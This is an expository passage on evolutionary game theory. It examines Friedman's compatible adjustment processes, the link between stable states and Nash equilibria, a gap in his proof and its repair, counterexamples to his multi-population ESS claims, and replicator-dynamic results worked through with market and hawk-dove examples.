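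Under the linear dynamic, the market obeys dp/dt = ½ − q and dq/dt = p − ½ as long as all strategies are in use. Paths near the centre are circles, but wider ones hit the edge of the square. If 90 per cent of buyers inspect and 90 per cent of sellers are honest at the start, the last cheat disappears after about 0.3 units of time and the last inspector about 1.5 units later. The market then stays at the corner where nobody inspects and nobody cheats. This corner isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a seller could earn 4 instead of 3 by cheating, but no cheats are left to imitate. It is also unstable, because cheating would spread if a few cheats returned.

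Friedman also presents these linear equations as the result of a learning process, but that process leads to different equations. Each new buyer usually copies a random predecessor, but occasionally sees what the predecessor earned, infers how the seller behaved and chooses the best reply. Buyers who see the outcome inspect with probability 1 − q, so p changes in proportion to 1 − q − p, and by the same reasoning q changes in proportion to p − q. The resulting paths spiral in to the centre. This learning rule is not compatible in either sense, because p can change even when q = ½ and both of the buyers' strategies earn the same. Compatibility therefore excludes some reasonable kinds of learning.

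### Nash equilibria and rest points

Under any weak compatible process, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, and every rest point at which all strategies are in use is a Nash equilibrium (Proposition 3.2).

At a Nash equilibrium, all the strategies in use within a population earn the same payoff. Weak compatibility then requires every Fᵢ to be zero. This holds in each population, so the state is a rest point.

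For the second part, suppose that a state is a rest point and that every strategy is in use. If the strategies in some population earned different amounts, Σ fᵢFᵢ would have to be positive, but it is zero because every Fᵢ is zero at a rest point. The strategies in each population therefore earn the same amount, and since they are all in use, nobody has a better alternative.

Both parts also hold for order compatible processes, by Proposition 3.1. Friedman infers that a compatible process always has a rest point, because a Nash equilibrium always exists. For admissible processes this follows without Nash's theorem, because the corners are rest points.

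The corners of the used-car market show why the second part requires every strategy to be in use. If unused strategies could reappear without a shock whenever they would outperform those in use, the corners would not be rest points. Friedman remarks that if admissibility were weakened in this way, the rest points would be exactly the Nash equilibria.

### Stable states must be Nash equilibria

Proposition 3.3 is the main theorem. If a process is weak compatible with a fitness function, then every evolutionary equilibrium of the process is a Nash equilibrium.

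Friedman's proof is by contradiction. Suppose that s* is an evolutionary equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Since s* is a rest point, all the strategies in use within each population earn the same payoff. Since s* is not a Nash equilibrium, some population has an unused strategy that would earn more than those in use. Let B be the set of that population's best strategies at s*, all of which are unused.

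Payoffs are continuous, so there is a neighbourhood of s* in which every strategy in B still earns more than every other strategy of that population. A slight disturbance of s* can bring all strategies into use. While the state then remains in the neighbourhood, each strategy in B gains share faster than each strategy outside B. The gains and losses in the population add up to zero, so the strategies in B must gain share as a group. Their combined share starts above zero and rises as long as the path stays near s*. But it is zero at s*, so the path cannot settle there. This contradicts the assumption that s* is an evolutionary equilibrium.

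The same reasoning works when the process ranks growth rates. The share-weighted average of the growth rates in a population is zero. Every strategy in B grows faster than every strategy outside it, so the average growth rate within B is positive and B's combined share rises.

The used-car market has a corner where all buyers inspect and all sellers are honest. For buyers, B contains only "don't inspect" there, which is the better choice whenever more than half of sellers are honest. If a few buyers stop inspecting, their share grows at least until half of the sellers are cheating, and by then the market is far from the corner.

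For continuous processes that rank growth rates, the conclusion holds even for rest points that are only Lyapunov stable. The earlier proof for the replicator dynamic still works if we replace the share of a single strategy with the combined share of B.

### A gap in the printed proof

The proof depends on each strategy in B gaining share faster than each strategy outside it. Order compatibility implies this ranking, but weak compatibility does not. Friedman states the proposition for weak compatible processes, and his proof uses the ranking without deriving it.

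To see what can go wrong, suppose that a population is at rest with strategies X and Y in use, each earning 2, while an unused strategy Z would earn 3. After a small shock, X earns 2.1, Y earns 2 and Z earns 3. Weak compatibility allows a flow in which X gains 20 people, Y loses 19 and Z loses 1, since

20 × 2.1 − 19 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 1 > 0.

The best strategy loses share even though it earns 50% more than Y. Each person who switches from Y to X gains only 0.1, but enough people switch to make up for the loss on Z.

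This is a gap in the argument, not a counterexample to the theorem. A counterexample would need a process that behaves like this and also returns every nearby path to the rest point. Weak compatibility makes this difficult, because at any state where X and Y earn exactly the same, a flow between them adds nothing to the sum, so Z must gain share.

When each population uses a single strategy, weak compatibility is enough by itself. Let everyone in some population use strategy a, and let an unused strategy b earn more. Introduce a small share of b and nothing else. Only a and b are now in use in that population, so whatever b gains, a loses. The condition Σ fᵢFᵢ > 0 reduces to

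(f_b − f_a)F_b > 0.

Near the original state, b earns more than a, so F_b is positive and b spreads. No other strategy can affect this, because the process cannot introduce a strategy that is absent. The original state is therefore not an evolutionary equilibrium.

This argument requires only that the population with the better alternative uses one strategy. The other populations may use any number. If some of them mix, the shares of their strategies may change while b spreads, but b continues to gain as long as it earns more than a. The condition always holds if the population with the better alternative has only two strategies, so the printed theorem holds for every game of the used-car kind. The gap concerns states at which a population uses at least two strategies and has a better one that it doesn't use.

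### A proof for the general case

Later work supplies the missing tool, the index of a rest point. In a plane, imagine a small loop around the rest point, with an arrow at each point on the loop showing the direction in which the process moves. The index is the number of full anticlockwise turns the arrow makes as we travel once anticlockwise round the loop. If the loop contains no rest point, the index is zero. The index stays the same when the process changes gradually into another, as long as no arrow on the loop shrinks to zero along the way.

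McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, sets out a version for any number of dimensions: an asymptotically stable rest point of a Lipschitz process always has index +1. This version reverses the arrows, which makes no difference in a plane. It also covers rest points on the boundary of the state space, where a loop around the point would pass outside the space. To handle these, McLennan extends the arrows beyond the boundary so that they lead back in. The boundary case matters here because a rest point that isn't Nash always leaves some strategy unused and so lies on the boundary.

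The other ingredient is a comparison process that John Nash used in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist. Let γᵢ be the amount by which strategy i beats its population's average payoff, or zero if it does not. In each population, the comparison process is

βᵢ = (γᵢ − sᵢ Σ γⱼ) / (1 + Σ γⱼ).

People move towards strategies that earn more than the average, including ones that nobody is using. A short calculation shows that

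Σ fᵢβᵢ = Σ γᵢ² / (1 + Σ γⱼ),

which is positive unless no strategy beats the average. The comparison process is therefore at rest at Nash equilibria and nowhere else.

McLennan uses these ideas to calculate the index of sets of Nash equilibria, but they also settle the case that Friedman's proof leaves open. Suppose that a Lipschitz, weak compatible process F has an evolutionary equilibrium s* that is not Nash. Then some neighbourhood of s* contains no other rest point of F and no Nash equilibrium, because all paths close to s* converge to it and the states near a state that isn't Nash aren't Nash either. The index of F on this neighbourhood is +1.

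The mixtures (1 − t)F + tβ gradually turn F into the comparison process β as t rises from 0 to 1. No state in the neighbourhood is a Nash equilibrium, so at each one β has a positive inner product with payoffs in at least one population. F's inner product with payoffs is not negative in any population. For t > 0, the mixture therefore has a positive inner product with payoffs in at least one population, so it cannot be zero. At t = 0 the mixture is F, which is zero only at s* and so not on the edge of the neighbourhood. Since no mixture is zero on the edge, the index stays the same as t rises, and β must also have index +1. But β has no rest point in the neighbourhood, so its index is zero. This contradiction proves the theorem for all Lipschitz processes that are weak compatible.

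McLennan considers an ordinary game, without own-population effects. The argument above needs only continuous payoffs, because the formula for Σ fᵢβᵢ holds whatever those payoffs depend on. Unlike the argument from ranked gains, it requires asymptotic stability, because Lyapunov stability alone does not guarantee that the index is +1.

Other work reaches stronger conclusions about stable behaviour. Swinkels's *Adjustment Dynamics and Rational Play in Games* (1993) gives conditions under which asymptotically stable behaviour is also "strategically stable", meaning that it satisfies a demanding refinement of Nash equilibrium that game theorists had based on ideal rationality. Demichelis and Ritzberger's *From evolutionary to strategic stability* shows that a connected set of Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable under some process in a broad class only if its index equals its Euler characteristic,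 a number that describes the set's shape and is 1 for a single point and 0 for a circle.

### What the theorem needs and what it leaves open

With the gap closed, the theorem rests on these conditions:

- Payoffs vary continuously with the state. Friedman assumes that they are differentiable, but the proofs make no use of this.
- The process is weak compatible in every population, and with the same payoffs that define the Nash equilibrium. Friedman himself gives an example of migration whose only symmetric rest point is stable but not a Nash equilibrium of the money payoffs, because those payoffs alone do not determine who moves.
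- The process is Lipschitz continuous, unless it ranks gains or growth rates by payoff or the population with the better alternative uses a single strategy.
- The state is stable against every small shock, including the arrival of any strategy on a population's list.

Friedman works in continuous time. He expects versions for separate generations to be routine, and notes that Nachbar and Larry Samuelson had independently obtained them for order compatible processes. He also conjectures that his results still hold if the learning rule changes over time, provided it remains compatible. The argument from ranked gains supports this conjecture, because it uses only the ranking at each moment.

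The theorem does not imply that an evolutionary equilibrium exists or that populations settle down. The used-car market has no evolutionary equilibrium under the replicator dynamic. Friedman also cites a single-population game with four strategies, due to Karl Sigmund and colleagues, that has none under either the replicator or the linear dynamic. That game has a stable cycle shaped like the seam of a baseball.

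Finally, as the coordination game showed, a Nash equilibrium need not be stable. In another of Friedman's examples, members of two populations meet and each can insist or yield. If both yield, they earn 2 each, and if both insist, they earn 1 each. If only one insists, the one who insists earns 4 and the other earns 3. When half of each population insists, everyone earns 2.5 whatever they do, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. But if slightly more than half of one population insists, yielding becomes the better choice in the other. As more people there yield, insisting becomes more profitable in the first population. Under any compatible process, the two populations move apart until one always insists and the other always yields. Each of the two possible end states is a strict Nash equilibrium and an evolutionary equilibrium.

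## Friedman's version of evolutionary stability and its flaw

A Nash equilibrium need not be stable, but in a single population under the replicator dynamic every ESS is stable, so one can show stability from the payoffs alone. Friedman extended the definition of an ESS to any number of populations and asked how far the link between ESS and stability still holds. He called any statement that ESS is necessary or sufficient for stability a "Maynard Smith conjecture".

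### Deviants in one population at a time

In Friedman's definition, deviants enter only one population. Start at a state s and let a small fraction ε of population k switch to some other strategy x, which may be mixed, while every other population stays as it was. Call the new state s′. Then s is an ESS if, for every population k and every such x,

fᵏ(sᵏ, s′) > fᵏ(x, s′)

when ε is small enough. The left-hand side is the average payoff of the residents of population k, and the right-hand side is that of the deviants. With one population, this is Maynard Smith and Price's definition. If ε shrinks to zero, the inequality becomes the Nash condition, so every ESS in Friedman's sense is a Nash equilibrium.

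Now suppose that there are no own-population effects. The deviants change only the shares in population k, and those shares don't affect payoffs in population k. We can therefore replace s′ with s, and the condition becomes

fᵏ(sᵏ, s) > fᵏ(x, s) for every x other than sᵏ.

This is the definition of a strict Nash equilibrium. The buyer-seller game has no strict equilibrium, so it has no ESS. If a few more buyers inspect when the game is at its central equilibrium, they earn as much as the other buyers until the sellers react.

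Selten reached the same conclusion for animals that exchange roles. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, notes that it holds in every game with several populations and no own-population effects. These effects are always absent when members of each population meet only members of the others. But Sandholm considers games without them exceptional when payoffs depend on aggregate behaviour, as on a congested road.

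Even a slight own-population effect can turn a mixed equilibrium into an ESS. The small costs that stabilise the central equilibrium of the buyer-seller game also shift it slightly. If x and y are the deviations of the shares of inspectors and honest sellers from their new equilibrium values, the advantage of inspecting is −ax − 2y and the advantage of honesty is 2x − by, where a and b are small positive numbers. When extra inspectors arrive and sellers have not yet reacted, y is zero and inspecting is the worse choice. Similarly, honesty is the worse choice when extra honest sellers arrive and buyers have not yet reacted. The equilibrium is therefore an ESS however small a and b are.

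### The regular version and Proposition 3.4

Friedman also adapted Taylor and Jonker's regular ESS by applying its two requirements to each population separately. The second requirement is that strategies which gain share lose payoff relative to the others, which means that the matrix of effects of shares on payoffs is negative definite. Friedman's version applies this requirement only to the effects of a population's own shares on its own payoffs, and omits the effects of one population's shares on another's payoffs.

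Proposition 3.4 collects the cases in which Friedman believed that a regular ESS is stable. Its four parts are:

- (a) A regular ESS is an evolutionary equilibrium under both the replicator dynamic and the linear dynamic.
- (b) If payoffs are also linear and every strategy is in use, the state is the only ESS and the only evolutionary equilibrium under either process.
- (c) In one population with two strategies and linear payoffs, the ESSs are exactly the evolutionary equilibria of every weak compatible process.
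- (d) If the fitness function is symmetric, a regular ESS is an evolutionary equilibrium of every weak compatible process.

Symmetry in part (d) means that playing r in state s earns as much as playing s in state r. Friedman says this suggests "team games", but the condition is much more restrictive. As he points out in his proof, it implies that no population affects the payoffs of any other.

### A stable state that is not an ESS

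Friedman took his first counterexample from Taylor and Jonker. A single population has three strategies and these payoffs:

| Own strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

When the shares are 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35, every strategy earns 86/35, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a group of mutants enters, of whom 18/35 play strategy 1 and 17/35 play strategy 2. They do as well against residents as the residents do. But against the mutants, a mutant averages 2773/1225 (about 2.26) and a resident averages 2746/1225 (about 2.24), so the state is not an ESS.

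It is nevertheless stable under both processes. The eigenvalues of the linear dynamic are (−2 ± i√101)/3. Their real part is negative, so deviations die out, and the imaginary part makes paths rotate. Under the replicator dynamic, a small deviation shrinks to about 22 per cent of its size with each circuit.

Taylor and Jonker explain why the mutants' higher average doesn't help them. If mutants make up a fraction ε of the population, the payoff to strategy 1 falls by 0.94ε and the payoff to strategy 2 rises by 0.6ε. Mutants who play strategy 2 therefore increase relative to those who play strategy 1. The population moves towards strategy 2, then circles the equilibrium and comes back closer to it. The mutants could keep their higher average only by sharing their gains to hold the two types in the ratio 18 to 17. An ESS must resist even mutants who coordinate in this way, which is more than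 stability requires when every individual acts alone.

The example works for a range of payoffs. Taylor and Jonker vary the payoff of strategy 2 against itself, which is 1 in the table. The mixed equilibrium is an ESS only when this payoff is below 0, but it remains stable up to 3.

Friedman compares the result with an earlier mistake in economics. John Hicks tried to characterise the stability of prices in several markets by negative definiteness. Paul Samuelson then showed that the correct criterion is that the eigenvalues have negative real parts. Negative definiteness makes the distance to equilibrium shrink at every moment, whereas Samuelson's criterion also allows paths that move away for a while as they spiral in.

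### An ESS that a compatible process leaves

Friedman's second counterexample concerns the opposite claim, that an ESS is always stable. It again has one population and three strategies:

| Own strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 34 | −29 |
| 2 | −26 | −5 | 31 |
| 3 | 31 | −29 | −2 |

When the three strategies have equal shares, each earns zero. If mutants play them with probabilities ⅓ + m, ⅓ + n and ⅓ − m − n, residents earn 9(m² + n²) more against mutants than mutants earn against each other. This difference is positive for all mutants, so the state is a regular ESS. Under the replicator and linear dynamics, paths spiral in towards the state, and a small deviation shrinks to about 70 per cent of its size in half a turn.

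Other order compatible processes spiral out. Suppose the shares of strategies 1, 2 and 3 differ from one third by +1, +0.1 and −1.1 percentage points. Strategies 1 and 3 then earn 0.303 each and strategy 2 earns −0.606, so strategy 2 must lose share while the other two gain equally. As the population moves, strategy 3 starts to earn more than strategy 1. Order compatibility now requires strategy 3 to gain share faster, but the difference may be tiny. Strategy 1 can therefore keep growing almost as fast as before until its payoff drops to strategy 2's. By then its share is about 1.8 points above one third.

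Friedman's process delays each change of direction in this way throughout each turn. In the limiting case, the population's deviations after half a turn are about −4.65, −0.47 and +5.12 points, and a full turn multiplies the original deviation by nearly 22. Friedman chooses directions just inside the permitted limits and blends them where the ranking of payoffs changes, so that the process is continuous.

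The counterexample shows that ranking changes by payoff is not enough to make a regular ESS stable, but it depends on a rather special process. Sandholm reports that Ross Cressman proved in 1997 that all smooth processes that rank growth rates by payoff have the same linear approximation as the replicator dynamic, apart from speed, near an equilibrium where every strategy is in use. In one population, a regular ESS is therefore stable under all these processes, except in degenerate cases where the speed is zero. The result doesn't apply to Friedman's process because that process isn't smooth at the equilibrium. However close the population is to equal shares, the direction of motion still changes sharply when the ranking of payoffs changes.

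### Friedman's verdict on ESS

Friedman concluded that Nash equilibrium is a very useful static concept and that ESS "has no such general usefulness". He doubted that any definition based on payoffs alone could pick out exactly the economically relevant equilibria, because people may adjust in so many plausible ways. He thought looking for useful classes of learning and imitation was more promising.

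Friedman made an exception for researchers interested only in the replicator or linear dynamic, for whom he considered the Maynard Smith conjectures "mostly correct". That judgment relies on part (a) of Proposition 3.4, which is false for two or more populations.

### A saddle that passes the test

Imagine that buyers and sellers each choose between two marketplaces, East and West. Buyers prefer the one with more sellers but dislike competing with other buyers, and sellers have the corresponding preferences. Let x be the share of buyers who choose East minus one half, and let y be the same for sellers. Suppose that the advantage of East over West is

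−x + 2y for a buyer, and
2x − y for a seller.

When both populations split evenly, neither marketplace has an advantage, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a regular ESS by Friedman's definition. If extra buyers go East while sellers stay evenly split, East becomes worse for buyers, and the same holds with buyers and sellers swapped. In each population, East's advantage changes by −1 per unit increase in that population's share going East, and both strategies are used.

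The replicator equations are

dx/dt = (¼ − x²)(−x + 2y)
dy/dt = (¼ − y²)(2x − y).

Near the centre, the x² and y² terms are negligible, so both equations are approximately linear. Deviations with x = y grow at rate ¼, and those with x = −y shrink at rate ¾. The eigenvalues are therefore ¼ and −¾, and the centre is a saddle, which paths approach along the line x = −y and leave along the line x = y. Under the linear dynamic, both eigenvalues double, to ½ and −1½, so the centre is still a saddle.

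If 51 per cent of each population starts in East, the replicator dynamic brings both shares to 75 per cent after about 13.5 units of time. Eventually everyone is in East.

Even deviants who enter only one population can set off this shift. Suppose that 52 per cent of buyers choose East while sellers are still evenly split. At first, the share of buyers in East falls, as Friedman's test predicts. But the extra buyers attract sellers. After about 1.1 units of time, about 51.75 per cent of buyers and 50.9 per cent of sellers are in East, and both shares rise from then on. Friedman's definition compares payoffs before the second population has reacted, but here the sellers' reaction makes East the better choice for buyers.

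No other compatible process makes the centre stable. Whenever x and y are positive and neither is more than twice the other, East is the better choice in both populations, so both deviations grow. At the edge of this region, one deviation stops changing while the other continues to grow, which keeps the path inside. Paths that start in this region therefore never return to the centre, however close to it they start.

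The example also contradicts part (b) of the proposition. Payoffs are linear and all strategies are in use at the even split, so part (b) implies that the even split is the only ESS and the only evolutionary equilibrium. In fact, "everyone in East" and "everyone in West" are both strict Nash equilibria and therefore ESSs, and they are the only evolutionary equilibria.

*Selfregulation of behaviour in animal societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) had classified a family of replicator equations that includes these ten years before Friedman's paper. The coupled hawk-dove game of Benndorf and colleagues also belongs to this family. With the payoffs used earlier, the hawks' advantage in the home population is −2(1 − κ)x − 2κy, where κ is the weight on meetings with the other population and x and y are now the deviations of the two hawk shares from one half. For every κ below 1, the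 own-population effect is negative, so the half-and-half state is a regular ESS in Friedman's sense. But its replicator eigenvalues are −½ and κ − ½, so it is stable only when κ is below one half, meaning that animals meet their own population more often than the other.

### The faulty step

Friedman's proof for the linear dynamic uses the squared distance V from the current state to the ESS. If V falls along every nearby path, the ESS is stable. Let zᵏ be the deviation in population k, and let Aᵏᵐ be the matrix of effects of population m's shares on payoffs in population k. When all strategies are in use, V changes, to a first approximation, at twice the rate

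Σₖ zᵏ·Aᵏᵏzᵏ + Σₖ≠ₘ zᵏ·Aᵏᵐzᵐ.

The first sum contains the effects within populations, and the second contains the effects between them. Friedman's ESS condition makes the first sum negative but does not constrain the second, because it covers deviations in only one population at a time. But Friedman here applies the inequality to the whole matrix and to every nearby state, including those in which several populations have deviated together.

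In the marketplace example, the first sum is proportional to −x² − y² and the second to 4xy. When x = y, their total is proportional to 2x², so the distance grows. For the replicator dynamic, Friedman extends the one-population proof by adding up a similar function for each population. The extension fails for the same reason, since the combined function's rate of change also includes the effects between populations.

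With one population there is no second sum, so part (a) holds. Part (d) also avoids the problem, because its symmetry condition makes the effects between populations zero. Part (a) also holds for games without own-population effects, where a regular ESS must be a strict equilibrium. More generally, part (a) can fail only if at least two populations use more than one strategy at the ESS. If only one population mixes, deviations in the others die out by themselves, and the one-population argument then applies to the population that mixes.

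The faulty step does no harm in Friedman's own example of buyers and sellers with small own-population costs. There, extra inspectors encourage honesty, while extra honesty discourages inspection. These effects contribute −2xy and +2xy to the second sum and cancel, leaving −ax² − by², which is negative. In the marketplace example, the two populations attract each other, so the effects reinforce rather than cancel. If we replace the 2 in both payoff advantages with c, the replicator eigenvalues become (−1 + c)/4 and (−1 − c)/4. The even split is then stable when c lies between −1 and 1 and a saddle when c is outside that range, but Friedman's test gives the same answer for every c.

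The test can also reject a stable state. Suppose the first strategy's advantage is ½x − 3y in the first population and 3x − y in the second. Extra users of the first strategy in the first population raise its payoff there, so the centre is not an ESS. But the replicator eigenvalues at the centre are about −0.06 ± 0.73i, so nearby paths spiral slowly into it.

A sound test for several populations must therefore allow for simultaneous deviations. Taylor's 1979 definition does this because it sums payoff advantages across all populations. Cressman's *Evolutionary Game-Theory with 2 Groups of Individuals* (1995) gives static conditions for two groups that guarantee stability under the replicator dynamic.

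## Populations that play only each other

Without own-population effects, Friedman's ESSs are the strict Nash equilibria, and the evolutionary equilibria under the replicator dynamic are also the strict Nash equilibria. Paths may circle a mixed Nash equilibrium forever, but such an equilibrium never attracts all nearby paths. Weibull credits this theorem to Hofbauer and Sigmund (1988) and to Ritzberger and Vogelsberger (1990).

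Strict equilibria attract nearby states. At a strict equilibrium, every alternative earns less than the strategy in use, and by continuity this remains true nearby. Each alternative's share of its population therefore shrinks exponentially.

A state in which each population uses a single strategy can attract nearby states only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. If some population has a better alternative, the state is not a Nash equilibrium, and Friedman's theorem rules it out. If an alternative b ties with the current strategy a, a few members of that population can switch to b without breaking the tie, because their payoffs do not depend on what their own population does. The population then has no tendency to return to a.

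This leaves the mixed states.

### Why no mixed state attracts

With two populations and two strategies in each, the replicator equations have the form

dp/dt = p(1 − p) a(q)
dq/dt = q(1 − q) b(p),

where a(q) and b(p) are the payoff advantages of each population's first strategy. Now divide both right-hand sides by p(1 − p)q(1 − q). This changes how fast the state moves along each path but not the path itself. The equations become

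dp/dτ = a(q) / [q(1 − q)]
dq/dτ = b(p) / [p(1 − p)],

where τ is the rescaled time. The speed of p no longer depends on p, and the speed of q no longer depends on q.

A small patch of states in the square keeps its area as it moves. All the states with the same q move sideways at the same speed, so the sideways motion shears the patch without changing its area. The same holds for the vertical motion. The patch may become long and thin, but it cannot shrink towards a single point, so no state can attract its surroundings. The closed orbits of the buyer-seller game are one way for a flow to preserve area.

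The argument extends to any number of strategies and populations. Hofbauer and Sigmund use a change of variables that makes this easy to see. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of the ratio between two shares in the same population changes at the rate

d/dt ln(sᵢ/sⱼ) = fᵢ − fⱼ.

Without own-population effects, the log ratio of two strategies' shares in a population changes at a rate that depends only on the other populations. If we use these log ratios as coordinates, no coordinate's rate of change depends on its own value, so the flow preserves volume in these coordinates. In single-population hawk-dove, by contrast, ln[h/(1 − h)], where h is the share of hawks, changes at rate 1 − 2h. This rate falls as h rises, so nearby states move closer together and the mixed state can attract.

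The argument so far covers states at which every strategy is in use. A mixed state may also lie on the boundary, with some strategies unused. The replicator dynamic never brings unused strategies back into use, so the states that use only the remaining strategies form a smaller game with its own replicator dynamic. The mixed state uses every strategy in that game, so by the same argument it cannot attract all nearby paths there. It therefore cannot be an evolutionary equilibrium of the full game, because an evolutionary equilibrium must attract paths from every nearby state, including those in the smaller game.

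For example, suppose used-car sellers can also close their business and earn nothing. The other sellers earn 2.5 at the mixed equilibrium, so closing dies out quickly after a shock. But the market then circles the equilibrium as before.

Mixed equilibria more readily meet the standards of theories based on ideal rationality. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, points out that equilibria in which every strategy is in use easily qualify as perfect equilibria.

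### Hawks and doves in two populations

Suppose that hawks and doves belong to two populations and meet only members of the other one. Let x and y be the shares of hawks. With the earlier payoffs, the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

If both populations start with the same share of hawks, the shares stay equal, and each follows the single-population equation towards one half. But any difference between the shares eventually grows. This is the coupled hawk-dove game with all meetings between populations, so the eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are −½ and ½, which makes it a saddle.

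Suppose that 51 per cent of the first population and 49 per cent of the second are hawks. Being a hawk is then slightly better than being a dove in the first population and slightly worse in the second. The shares of hawks reach 90 and 10 per cent after about 8.4 units of time, and 99 and 1 per cent after about 11. In the end the first population consists of hawks and the second of doves. A hawk who switched would earn 1 instead of 2, and a dove who switched would earn −1 instead of 0, so this is a strict Nash equilibrium. The state with the two populations exchanged is also a strict Nash equilibrium.

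The two populations may seem to approach the mixed equilibrium before they separate. The ratio x(1 − x) / [y(1 − y)] stays constant along every path, because its numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y). If hawks start at 80 per cent of the first population and 79 per cent of the second, both shares fall at first. When the second share reaches 50 per cent, the first is at about 59 per cent. Hawks then gain in the first population and continue to decline in the second.

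Paths cannot cross the line x = y, so the population that starts with more hawks always ends up with only hawks. Weibull calls this outcome polarisation. He also notes that a symmetric equilibrium can lose stability but not gain it when the model moves from one population to two.

This result holds for any compatible process, not only the replicator dynamic. As in Friedman's game of insisting and yielding, every such process moves the populations further apart once x is above one half and y is below it.

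### When a mixed equilibrium can attract

The outcome depends more on the process in games where one side wants to match and the other wants to differ. In matching pennies, members of two populations choose heads or tails. A member of the first population wins if the choices match, and a member of the second wins if they differ. A win pays 3 and a loss pays 1. Let x and y be the shares of the first and second populations that choose heads. With m = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), the average payoffs are 2 + m in the first population and 2 − m in the second.

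Under the standard replicator dynamic, the product H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant and paths circle the centre, as in the used-car market. Maynard Smith proposed a different version in 1982, the payoff-adjusted replicator dynamic, which divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff:

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ [fᵢ(s) − f̄(s)] / f̄(s).

All payoffs must be positive for this to make sense. In a single population, the division changes only the speed along each path. With two populations it also changes the paths, because the two averages differ. In matching pennies, H now grows at rate

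−2m/(2 + m) + 2m/(2 − m) = 4m²/(4 − m²).

This is positive unless x or y equals one half, and no path stays on those lines except at the centre. H therefore rises towards its peak, and every path that starts with all strategies in use converges to the mixed equilibrium.

This happens because the losing population now reacts faster. If most members of both populations choose heads, the first population is winning and moves further towards heads, while the second is losing and moves back towards an even split. The losing population always moves towards an even split and the winning one away from it, so speeding up the losers turns the loops into inward spirals.

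The size of the effect depends on the level of payoffs. If we add 10 to every payoff, the standard replicator dynamic does not change, but under the adjusted version H grows about one thirty-sixth as fast near the centre. Multiplying all of one population's payoffs by the same number changes the standard dynamic but not the adjusted one.

Neither version is the obvious choice for social behaviour. Weibull derives the adjusted dynamic from imitation in which a person's chance of being copied is proportional to their payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in cyclic games of this kind, the equilibrium becomes attracting when each imitator observes two or more people instead of one. As the number of people observed grows, the process approaches the adjusted dynamic.

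According to Weibull's textbook, the theorem about mixed states still holds if each population adjusts at its own constant multiple of the standard speed, or at a multiple that never falls as the population's average payoff rises. It does not apply to the adjusted dynamic because that dynamic's multiple falls as the average payoff rises.

Best-response dynamics also make the centre attract. Here a small fraction of each population reconsiders at any time and switches to the best reply to the other population's current behaviour. If x and y are both above one half, for example, the best replies are heads in the first population and tails in the second, so

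dx/dt = 1 − x and dy/dt = −y.

The distance V = |2x − 1| + |2y − 1| then changes at rate 2(1 − x) − 2y = −V. The same equation holds in the other three quarters of the square, so about 5 per cent of the distance remains after three units of time. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a version of this argument that covers every zero-sum game. Best-response dynamics are not in Friedman's admissible class, because they can bring back unused strategies and change direction abruptly when the best reply changes.

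### Faces closed under better replies

If only strict equilibria attract, many games have no evolutionary equilibrium under the standard replicator dynamic. One response is to predict which strategies will survive without predicting their shares. Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games*, did this with faces of the state space. Choosing one or more strategies for each population defines a face, which contains all the states that use only those strategies. A face can be a single corner, an edge or the whole space.

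A face is closed under better replies if, at every state in it, the chosen strategies include every strategy that earns at least its population's average. When individuals meet at random, it is enough to check that, at each corner of the face, every strategy outside the face earns strictly less than the strategy its population is using.

The theorem covers all payoff-positive processes, under which strategies that earn more than their population's average become more common and those that earn less become less common. Under every such process, a face is asymptotically stable exactly when it is closed under better replies. A set is asymptotically stable if paths that start close to it stay close and converge to it, though not necessarily to any one state in it.

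If the face is closed, then at nearby states every strategy outside it earns less than the average and dies out. If it is not closed, then at some corner of the face an outside strategy does at least as well as the strategy in use. On the edge from this corner towards the outside strategy, the process either moves away from the face or doesn't move at all.

As an example, let buyers and sellers of used cars also have the option of trading online, where cheating is impossible. Someone who goes online meets no one who has stayed offline:

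| | Honest seller | Cheating seller | Online seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer inspects | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer doesn't inspect | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Online buyer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

The corner where everyone trades online is a strict Nash equilibrium, so it is a closed face. The square of offline states is also closed, because both sides earn at least 1 at each of its corners and anyone who went online alone would earn nothing. Under the replicator dynamic, online trade dies out if less than a sixth of each population starts online, and takes over if more than four ninths of each does. No smaller face within the offline square is closed, because at every corner one side would earn more by moving to the next. The theory therefore predicts that trade stays offline, but not how many buyers inspect.

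This test can be hard to pass. Suppose we replace the online market with an option for sellers to close for a sure payoff of 1.5. Honest sellers always earn more than this, and so do cheats at the mixed equilibrium. But when all buyers inspect, a cheat earns only 1. If the market is near the corner where all buyers inspect and all sellers cheat, closing spreads, so the original square is not stable.

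The whole state space is always a closed face, but it may be the only one. This is the case in the original used-car market, so the theorem rules nothing out there.

Ritzberger and Weibull also proved that every closed face contains a set of Nash equilibria that persists under small changes in payoffs, though most states in the face may not be Nash equilibria. Other kinds of attracting set need not contain a Nash equilibrium. Weibull points out that some processes make paths in matching pennies spiral outwards towards the four edges of the square, which contain no Nash equilibrium. Friedman's theorem applies to single states and does not extend to every attracting set.

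### Strict equilibrium sets

Payoff ties can also prevent any single state from attracting. In the territory game used to illustrate Selten's limit ESS, intruders stay away, so owners earn the same whether they would yield or fight. No single state attracts in this game because nothing corrects a drift in what owners would do, although the drift doesn't matter.

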